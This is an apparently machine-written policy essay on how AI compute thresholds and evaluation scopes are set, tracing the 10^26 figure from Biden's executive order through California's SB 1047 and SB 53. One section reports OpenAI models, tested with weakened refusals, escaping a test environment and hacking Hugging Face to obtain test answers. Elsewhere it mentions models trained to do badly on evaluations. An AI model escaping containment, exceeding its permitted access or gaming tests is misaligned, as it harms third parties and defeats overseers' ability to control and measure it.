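# Who sets AI compute thresholds and evaluation categories, and whether independence matters

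## What compute thresholds and evaluation scopes are, and who can set them

A rule for advanced AI has to specify which models it covers. Since 2023, the usual method has been a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the rule applies to a model or its developer. Computation is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and the European Union's 2024 AI Act set one of 10^25. Both are aimed at frontier models, the most capable of their time. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025, but state legislators continued to use its threshold.

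Once a model crosses a compute threshold, somebody tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The evaluation scope sets out which models the tester examines, for which risks and under what conditions. Setting thresholds and scopes is more than an engineering matter, because whoever does it (the definer, for short) also decides which companies bear the cost and which dangers nobody has a duty to look for.

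### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts step by step as the model works through text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For models of the usual design, engineers estimate the total as

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. When the model makes its prediction for a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Tracing the error back through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, so 4 more. The formula counts only "active" parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, networks with many parts that send each token through only a few of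 them. Parameters in the other parts add no operations for that token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 but well below the American threshold of 10^26.

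Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 49 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 2.9 × 10^11 operations. Training would pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations only above roughly 34 trillion tokens, more than twice the number Meta used. On Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens, a model of this size would take 4.6 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. These figures don't show which of the two models is more capable or more dangerous.

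Training compute can also be estimated from the number of chips used and how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest defence of such thresholds, calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Llama's total is therefore some 200,000 chip-weeks at full speed, and more in practice, since chips rarely reach their rated speed. This matters for enforcement because a company that rents out chips can roughly check a developer's figure without seeing the model's design.

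### The choices inside a threshold

The number chosen for a compute threshold attracts attention, but it has less support than one might expect. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objected that no policy had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a larger or smaller number. Later writers mostly agree. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, found nothing in the machine-learning literature to suggest that catastrophic potential begins around 10^26. Most supporters of SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that used this figure, defended the figure as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. Proposals for international AI treaties differ even more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four that name a level above which training would be illegal. One sets the limit at 10^24, one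 at 10^25 and two at 10^27, a thousandfold range.

The definition of training is less visible and can matter as much. Developers pre-train a model on a huge amount of text, then improve it in post-training through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Under the European act, the compute for all these steps is added together, along with the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that the known statistical laws relate performance to pre-training compute, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew), and that recounting after every small modification would be impractical. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported outside estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of the total, with many observers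 expecting more.

Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 operations on pre-training. If later stages add 1%, the model stays under the 10^25 threshold whether or not those stages are counted. If they make up 20% of the total, the cumulative count is about 1.1 × 10^25, so the model exceeds the threshold only if they are counted.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a large "teacher", opens a wider gap. Generating a trillion tokens with a model of Llama's size takes about 8 × 10^23 operations (2 per parameter per token, since there is no backward pass), less than a tenth of the European threshold. The 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher don't count toward the student's total unless a rule includes them. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a commentary by the law firm Fenwick, raises distillation as a possible way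 to stay under the European threshold, but adds that the act allows officials to classify a model on other grounds, such as benchmark results.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that a drafter has to answer, including whether compute counts twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved point, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Another such question is when fine-tuning creates a new model. Under SB 1047, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have become a new covered model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute.

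Legislators may also add a cost or revenue test. A late amendment to SB 1047 restricted it to models that cost at least $100 million in compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price, so on their estimate the bill would not have covered a model just over the compute threshold. A revenue test is based on the firm rather than the model. It exempts a small company whatever it trains, and could exempt a rich laboratory that has not yet begun to sell anything.

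The developer normally reports the compute count. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition. Heim and Koessler pointed regulators to guidance on how to count compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. A legislature can thus choose the threshold and still leave the counting method to the companies it regulates.

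### The choices inside an evaluation

An evaluation scope also involves several decisions, beginning with which models to test. A rule may cover only models on sale or also those a company uses internally, and it may require a new test after each update. Heim and Koessler suggested retesting improved versions periodically and whenever they amount to a new model family.

The choice of which risks to test for is more contentious. A tester who checks whether a model helps with weapons will learn little about racial bias or false medical advice. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from the research arm of the developer Cohere, argued that compute thresholds draw safety staff towards hypothetical dangers and away from present ones such as misinformation and toxic output. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 essay in Transformer, conceded that the thresholds are poorly suited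 to those present harms but defended them for "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models do not yet have but may soon acquire.

Tools and access can change a result even when the model stays the same. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements, such as better prompting and tool use, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A tester who leaves them out may be measuring a much weaker system than a determined user could assemble. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the answers considerably.

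Finally, the definer sets the pass mark, which might be a fixed score, a comparison between people who have the model and people who have only a search engine, or the judgment of experts. It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability and has not just failed to show it, and Heim and Koessler warn that companies may choose which tests to run or train a model to do badly on them. A report that a model passed therefore means very little unless readers know who chose the tasks and what would have counted as failing.

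### Who can define, and what independence means

Developers define evaluation categories in their safety frameworks, published policies that state what dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a given level. Legislatures write thresholds into statutes, which makes them certain but slow to change. Agencies can move faster if the law lets them. Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to revise its technical conditions regularly, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and the AI Act empowers the Commission to amend the European threshold. An appointed panel has whatever authority its appointer gives it. Outside testers may have no formal power over categories, but they often decide what counts as a dangerous ability in practice by choosing the tasks and conditions for tests. Several of these groups usually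 share the work. Under Biden's order, the White House set the threshold, Commerce could change it, and developers counted the compute they used.

People who ask for an "independent" definer may be concerned with whether the regulated company pays for it, or with who appoints its members and can dismiss them. They may also be concerned with career ties, since an official with no financial stake today may have come from a developer or hope to join one. Public funding removes the need for the company's money, but even a body that is independent in all these ways can depend on the developer for information, because it sees only the models, records and settings that the company agrees to show.

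People in the compute debate have such ties too. Hooker led Cohere's research arm when she published her critique, though it is unclear which policy would have favoured Cohere. By her account, no deployed model met the 10^26 threshold in mid-2024, so it placed no burden on Cohere at the time. Her own proposal, to examine the top 5 to 10% of models each year on an index of several measures, might have covered Cohere's models. She also argued that compute thresholds could penalise multilingual models, which Cohere builds. Dean Ball, the other prominent critic, later joined the White House science office. These ties are reasons to check the arguments carefully, but they do not settle whether the arguments are right.

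Most obviously, a company that helps set a threshold can gain by being exempt from it. If its largest training run took 8 × 10^25 operations, it has a reason to prefer a threshold of 10^26. A company can also gain from a rule that covers it if its rivals find the rule harder to bear. Transformer's essay argued that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would ruin many startups and entrench the largest firms. If the evaluation categories match the tests a developer already runs, it can comply at almost no extra cost, while a competitor with a different testing programme has to start again. Compliance may also bring legal protection. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the official code of practice is presumed to obey the act, so a company that helps write the code helps decide what it must do to earn that presumption. Government agencies and testing firms have interests too,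 since a low threshold gives an agency more to supervise and a testing firm more customers.

Economists and political scientists use the term "regulatory capture" when regulated firms shape rules to serve themselves rather than the public. This can happen without bribery or bad faith. A handful of companies have a great deal at stake in where a regulatory line is drawn and can send specialists to every consultation, while the public's stake is spread across millions of people. Officials may come to see the subject as the companies do because the companies explain it to them.

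Shutting developers out is a problem because they hold most of the relevant knowledge. The training compute of many models is not public, nor is the split between pre-training and later stages. Hooker, Heim and Koessler, and Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree about much else, but they all describe governments as short of technical expertise. Someone with no ties to the industry might set a threshold that covers the wrong models or that engineers can easily evade. It seems more useful to ask who checks the information developers supply and who makes the final decision.

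### Compute as a first filter: the arguments of 2024 and what became of them

Heim and Koessler treat training compute as a "very crude" proxy for risk. More compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Compute is still useful because a developer can estimate it before a training run begins, outsiders can verify it without learning trade secrets, and a company using a fixed training method cannot reduce it without making the model worse. It also tracks the cost of training, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Direct tests of ability are better indicators of risk, but they are expensive, easier to manipulate and impossible to run on a model that does not exist yet. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute to identify which models deserve closer scrutiny,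 and using that scrutiny to determine what safeguards those models need.

Hooker disputed the first link, arguing that better data and methods were letting small models overtake large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. She also argued that the statistical laws relating compute to error do not reliably predict which abilities will appear at what scale. She cited the executive order's lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models as a warning. At least one model had already exceeded it sixfold without posing a clearly greater risk, and a developer could avoid the category by keeping biological data under half of the training set.

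In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball objected to compute thresholds on economic grounds. He argued that compute is a cost, which companies try to cut whether or not they are regulated. If officials raise the threshold as frontier models use more compute, it covers only the largest firms, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less. If officials leave it unchanged, falling prices bring much of the industry under supervision.

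In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its performance improves with the computing power it uses while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the smaller o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. These models weakened Heim and Koessler's case for relying on training compute. Heim and Koessler had expected that if training compute stopped tracking risk, it would do so gradually, and they had advised regulators to ignore post-training compute because it was small. Their claim that compute should serve only as an initial filter holds up better, but such a filter could still exclude a small reasoning model before anyone had tested it.

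Some of the critics' forecasts have also held up better than others. Hooker was right to stress the compute used when a model runs. Her complaint that the thresholds covered almost no models applied to 2024, and the worry since then has been closer to the opposite. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. These projections fit Ball's warning about a fixed threshold, but they fit less well with his suggestion that pressure to save compute would undermine thresholds by keeping capable models below them. Firms need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, but the leading ones have tended to use the savings to build something bigger. By 2025, Ball himself expected the most powerful models to exceed any threshold that had been set.

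Proposed fixes to compute thresholds would still leave somebody a judgment to make, though a different one. Transformer suggested counting reinforcement learning or even inference (the computation a model uses when answering), or adding a clause for models of "similar capabilities". It admitted that the clause was a fudge, and somebody would have to judge the similarity. Under Hooker's yearly percentile, somebody must choose the index. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies instead of models, for example by their annual spending on AI research. That would cover a large developer's small models but might miss a little-known firm that distils a strong one, and somebody must still choose the spending threshold. As of September 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the three regimes he compared (the European act, the revoked American order and the emerging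 British code) imposed any duty tied to inference. He too would keep training compute as a preliminary screen, though he calls it insufficient by itself.

The evidence isn't enough to determine the right number for a compute threshold, so who sets it matters much more than it otherwise would. For any threshold or evaluation category, the relevant questions are who chose it, what evidence they used, whom they consulted beforehand, which models and companies it covers, who gains from where it is set, and who can revise it. The question of revision is easy to neglect while a threshold is new. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would reach a threshold set at ten times the current largest run in about twenty months.

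## The American line at 10^26 operations, from the White House to the states

### A stopgap in an executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It required reports to the government from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, very capable general-purpose models. Companies had to describe their training activities, who held the model's weights (the parameters that training produces), how they protected those weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, they also had to report any tests they had run on the model relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events or self-replication.

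The order's thresholds, 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined others. The 10^26 threshold that California later wrote into a statute therefore began as a stopgap, which the Secretary could have replaced without further action by the president or Congress.

Section 4.2 also required owners to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with networking above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that maximum, a cluster would take a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. At a third of that speed, it would take about five weeks. The smallest reportable cluster could therefore finish the smallest reportable training run within weeks, though Section 4.2 doesn't give this as the reason for choosing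 the two figures.

The order also applied the 10^26 figure to a narrower danger, malicious cyber activity. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that could help with such activity. Until Commerce defined those models, any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of this kind would count. Cyber risk is unlikely to begin at the same amount of compute as every other risk in the order, so the figure makes more sense as a marker for models larger than any that existed at the time.

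### What is known about the choice of 10^26

Section 4.2 gives no reason for either figure, and there is little public evidence of who proposed them. However, 10^26 had already appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), published in July 2023, about three months before the order. The paper discussed how a regulator might define models that could have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Its appendix described one simple approach, which was to cover any foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one) above some amount of compute, and gave 10^26 FLOP as an example. The paper argued that more compute goes with greater ability, which is a reason to have a compute threshold but not a reason to choose 10^26 over 3 × 10^25. There is also no clear evidence that the White House took its figure from this paper, and two groups could easily have separately chosen a round power of ten just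 above the largest known training runs.

The White House could have chosen a lower threshold. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), published the same month as the order, proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who train large models. It suggested starting the checks at the amount of compute used to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. Estimates collected in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) put GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10^25 operations and Claude 2 at 3.9 × 10^24, so that threshold would have been between 4.5 and 26 times lower than the order's and would have covered leading products of the day.

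The order's general threshold covered neither these nor any other publicly known model. It was "designed to capture future developments in AI", according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Hooker pointed out that at least one model already exceeded the biological threshold, which the order set in the same sentence. Whoever set the thresholds may have had evidence that biological models become dangerous at a much smaller size, or may have worried less about burdening that field.

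*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares thresholds above the frontier (10^26 operations), at it (10^25) and below it (10^24). The highest would apply only to future models, whose new abilities are hard to predict. Models at the second may already be dangerous, and the third is the most cautious but may burden developers unnecessarily. The White House's threshold matches the highest of these, which burdens developers least in the short term and seems reasonable for a duty to report. *Data-Centric AI Governance* objected that the largest models of 2024 were already good enough for harmful uses, yet all fell below 10^26. That objection is weaker if compute thresholds are meant for anticipated dangers rather than present ones, as Transformer's 2024 essay argued.

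The best-documented outside contributor to the order is the RAND Corporation, a research institute with many government clients. The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, citing Politico's reporting that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had worked on Section 4 in particular. The senator also wrote that the order contains all six recommendations from a RAND official's testimony to Congress in September 2023. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, in which RAND gave initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports the spokesperson's statement that RAND exists to do research and then share it.

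According to the letter, Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. Tasha McCauley, a RAND adjunct, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, and the foundation Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million that year for work on AI risks. The letter is partisan. Much of it accuses the administration of censorship, and it calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although DailyAI links the foundation's money to the technology billionaire Dustin Moskovitz. But Matheny's and McCauley's ties are specific and worth knowing about. The letter does not say who chose the 10^26 threshold.

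Asking who gained doesn't help much either. A threshold above every existing model placed no burden on Anthropic and OpenAI at first, as one would expect if people friendly to them had drafted it. But they were among the companies most likely to cross it next, and a lower threshold would have put more of the burden on their smaller rivals. The choice is consistent with favouritism, caution about regulating too early, and somebody picking a round number under time pressure.

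*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order had shown compute reporting to be administratively workable by the time President Trump revoked it in January 2025, though it accepts that nobody had tested the accuracy of such reports against a developer trying to evade them. The claim of workability is generous, since Heim and Koessler found that no developer had officially reported a model at the general threshold by July 2024.

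### SB 1047 and the panel that followed

While the order was still in force, California's legislature considered a bill that used the same threshold. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers above the threshold to write safety protocols before training, to be able to shut a model down, and to assess its risks, subject to outside audits. It would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. There was little new evidence for the 10^26 figure, but the bill attached much heavier consequences to it. A company caught by a badly placed threshold might have been unable to release its product, whereas under the order it had to file a report.

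SB 1047's drafters provided for revising the definition of a covered model. An amendment described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis would have let a new Frontier Model Division update it from 2027. In the version that LegiPlex summarises, the power belonged to the state's Government Operations Agency, which had to issue new regulations every year and get a board to approve them. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the old definition would remain if the agency adopted no regulation before January 2027. The 10^26 threshold would therefore have stayed in place if a staff shortage or a disagreement with the board had kept the agency from acting.

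Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also wrote that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. He then asked three people to lead an expert report: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* described Li as a prominent opponent of SB 1047 and reported that the group took feedback from more than 60 experts.

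*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. Its principle on scoping, or choosing which companies a rule covers, is that thresholds are imperfect but often necessary. The report recommends that legislatures first decide what a policy should achieve, then choose a threshold that suits that aim, whether it is based on compute, the number of users or something else. It also calls for a way to update the number and to replace the measure itself when it stops working. In principle, this goes further than SB 1047's provision for revision, though it leaves the drafter to find the right measure.

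The panel did not reject thresholds altogether, even though it was appointed by the governor who vetoed SB 1047 and co-led by a critic of the bill. But one of its own examples shows a problem with 10^26. The frontier models it lists from March 2025 include Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. By the usual formula, a model of that size would reach 10^26 operations only after about 520 trillion training tokens, more than thirty times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but hardly enough to close that gap. The panel evidently chose its frontier models by what they could do, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 would leave out one of them.

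### What changed between drafts of SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped most of SB 1047's demands and asked mainly for disclosure. In the draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis described in July 2025, a "large developer" was anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027 the state's Attorney General could redefine the term each year. The draft listed what the Attorney General had to consider:

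- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and governments
- whether a developer could tell before training that the rules would apply
- how simple the test was
- whether outsiders could verify the answer

This power did not extend to poorer developers or ones well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General found that such developers could create a catastrophic risk, the remedy was a report to the legislature, which alone could bring them under the law.

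The committee proposed adding a revenue test of $100 million, to spare small startups, and yearly outside audits from 2030. By September the bill had changed in several ways, which the same committee's second analysis lists as ways "to address opposition concerns". The amended bill dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and no longer required companies to publish their risk assessments for models used internally. It also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can act on its recommendations.

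Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended, while Anthropic supported it. Lobbying clearly narrowed the bill, but the analysis does not show which opponents obtained which changes. The definition of a "catastrophic" risk became broader, however, with the threshold falling from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

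Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. It requires any developer above 10^26 operations to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and regularly send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also covers developers that have started a training run and intend to use that much compute, so a company can't wait until it passes the threshold to comply.

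Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. A company whose sales take off in January, though, does not face those duties until the following year. Raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million helped developers with revenue between the two figures, since the richest were above both.

| Instrument | Compute threshold | Money test | Who could revise the definition |
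|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 | $100 million in compute | Government Operations Agency, with a board's approval |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | 10^26 | None, then $100 million in revenue | Attorney General |
| SB 53 as signed | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | Legislature, on yearly advice |

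There is a case for letting elected legislators decide, because they answer to voters and companies can plan around a statute more easily than around a yearly regulation. It is still odd that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because a framework has to keep pace with the technology, then a year later signed SB 53, which has the same threshold and a slower process for changing it. The best defence is probably that SB 53 requires much less of companies, so a mistake about who is covered does less harm.

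### The incident definition and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both run with weakened refusals to measure their hacking ability. A hearing paper from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the intrusion was meant to get the answers to the test.

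SB 53 probably does not require a report of the attack. The law makes developers report a "critical safety incident", which the September 2025 text defines mostly by harm. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that the attack meets the deception provision because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking and not deception, but the case would be difficult to make.

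The July 2025 draft would have made the question simpler, because it counted a loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property" and did not require the deception to raise catastrophic risk. The property-damage wording was dropped among the changes made for the bill's opponents. SB 53 also requires a public report on a model only when the developer releases it, so the unreleased model would have appeared, at most, in the confidential summaries of internal risks. Lowering the 10^26 threshold would have changed none of this. The law's definition of an incident can exclude an event even when the law clearly covers the model.

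In November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. The suit's claims, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), are public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, and neither depends on how much compute went into a model. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it is strengthening its controls and better isolating its test environments.

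### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois now have their own frontier AI laws. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) says that Assemblymember Alex Bores built New York's RAISE Act on SB 53, but the final version of SB 53 can't have been the model for the bill that New York's legislators first passed. They passed it on June 12, 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), which at that time still described SB 53 as a whistleblower bill. The final version could have influenced what came later.

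Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, was the first state law to require outside safety auditors. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that these auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

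*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that runs to June 2026, found that states and countries agree on broad outlines but disagree on key definitions and on who should be covered. It adds that such details have often stopped legislation. It also found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California fits this pattern, since SB 1047 was vetoed and SB 53 was signed.

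In Congress, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill in June 2026 with a transparency framework similar to SB 53 and RAISE. They later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, described as a federal version of the same approach. By his preliminary reading, the full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenues and very large spending on AI, so the bill borrows much of the state framework but defines its strictest category by money. Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed something close to this in 2025. An early objection to the bill was that a regulator could move its thresholds. Newsom's panel had wanted thresholds to be easy to revise, but some developers of open models think a future government could use that power to shut them down.

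### The November 2026 proposals and the people behind them

In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Newsom issued an order reviving parts of SB 1047 that he had previously rejected, including the "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order also convened an expert panel to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18.

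The official summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this category is far wider than SB 53's and would include a startup that trains a small model on rented chips. But CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says that developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate shutdown. If legislators adopt both, they will still need some test for "large", whether 10^26 operations or something else.

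Two other recommendations bear on definitions. One would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and expand incident reporting to government agencies. The other would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, meaning to have AI systems build new ones. The threshold of 10^26 operations measures the size of a single model's training, whereas this figure would indicate how far a company had automated its research.

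The official biographies of the panel's four members list no current post at an AI developer. Alondra Nelson is a former acting director of the White House science office, and Rob Reich of Stanford once advised the federal AI Safety Institute. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins studies AI alignment and regulation, and Jason Goldman was an early product leader at Google and Twitter. They appear to have more distance from the regulated companies than RAND's president had in 2023. But the governor who appointed them and announced their results had political interests of his own. CalMatters notes that many expect him to run for president, and he used the report to attack the federal government's inaction.

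Eight days earlier, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, for the Carnegie Endowment. They count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They defend SB 53 on the grounds that it generates evidence, because companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check the claims. On that view, a coverage rule should be judged partly by what the state would fail to learn. A developer outside both tiers has no duty to supply a framework or an incident report, so if officials drew the category too narrowly, they may have little information that would show it.

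The author notes list contributors' later jobs. Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 expert report, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who served on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen works for California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives SB 53's incident reports. Two others have joined Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

These moves do not show that any company shaped the text. According to the notes, Cuéllar, Ball and Chen finished their work on the report at their previous institutions. The hope of a job can influence a writer before any offer arrives, but evidence of that would have to appear in the advice, for example in a coverage rule that suited Anthropic or OpenAI. Ball published his objections to compute thresholds in 2024, well before he joined OpenAI, so they would be hard to attribute to his new employer. Chen's move would raise the opposite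 concern, that an official may come to favour rules that give his agency more to do. It could also help the state, which badly needs people who understand the subject.

The notes are better evidence of how few people do this work. Singer, Cuéllar, Ian Klaus and Dawn Song contributed to both the 2025 report and the Carnegie one. Hadfield reviewed a draft of the 2025 report and then sat on the 2026 panel. Markus Anderljung also reviewed the 2025 draft. He was lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that had used 10^26 as its example. None of this is improper, and most of these people are obvious choices. But a legislature that asks for a second opinion may get it from colleagues of those who gave the first, so agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

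### Why the number stayed

The 10^26 threshold may have survived partly because a number is easy to copy. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) predicted that compute thresholds might spread because they offer an "easy" way to categorise models. By July 2025, 10^26 had "emerged as a standard" for additional scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists 10^26 operations among its tests of a company's size, alongside $500 million in revenue and 500 employees, and would let a commission adjust that number of operations.

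Changes to SB 53 between July and September 2025 suggest that legislators copied its compute threshold rather than working it out afresh. The revenue figure, death toll, penalty and audit requirement all changed, but the compute threshold stayed at 10^26 operations. If legislators had worked out each figure themselves, one would expect the threshold to have changed too as evidence and lobbying came in. The July draft would also have required the Attorney General to consider similar thresholds elsewhere, making copying part of the official procedure.

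But other explanations fit the same facts. Opponents may have left 10^26 alone because a higher revenue test gave smaller companies what they wanted. A common number also lets a developer that operates under several laws do one calculation for all of them. And SB 1047 and the July draft of SB 53 both kept the old figure in place if officials failed to act. Copying cannot explain every choice, because the European Union chose 10^25 after the American figure was public, and the FRONTIER Act bases its licensing scheme on money. Convenience seems to explain where American drafters start better than where they end up.

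The threshold has also stayed fixed while training runs have grown. If the largest run used GPT-4's estimated 2.2 × 10^25 operations when Biden signed the order, and the largest runs grew fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, they would have passed 10^26 in late 2024, reached about 3 × 10^26 when Newsom signed SB 53, and stood near 1.6 × 10^27 by November 2026. These extrapolations suggest that the threshold has gone from more than four times the largest run to perhaps a sixteenth of it.

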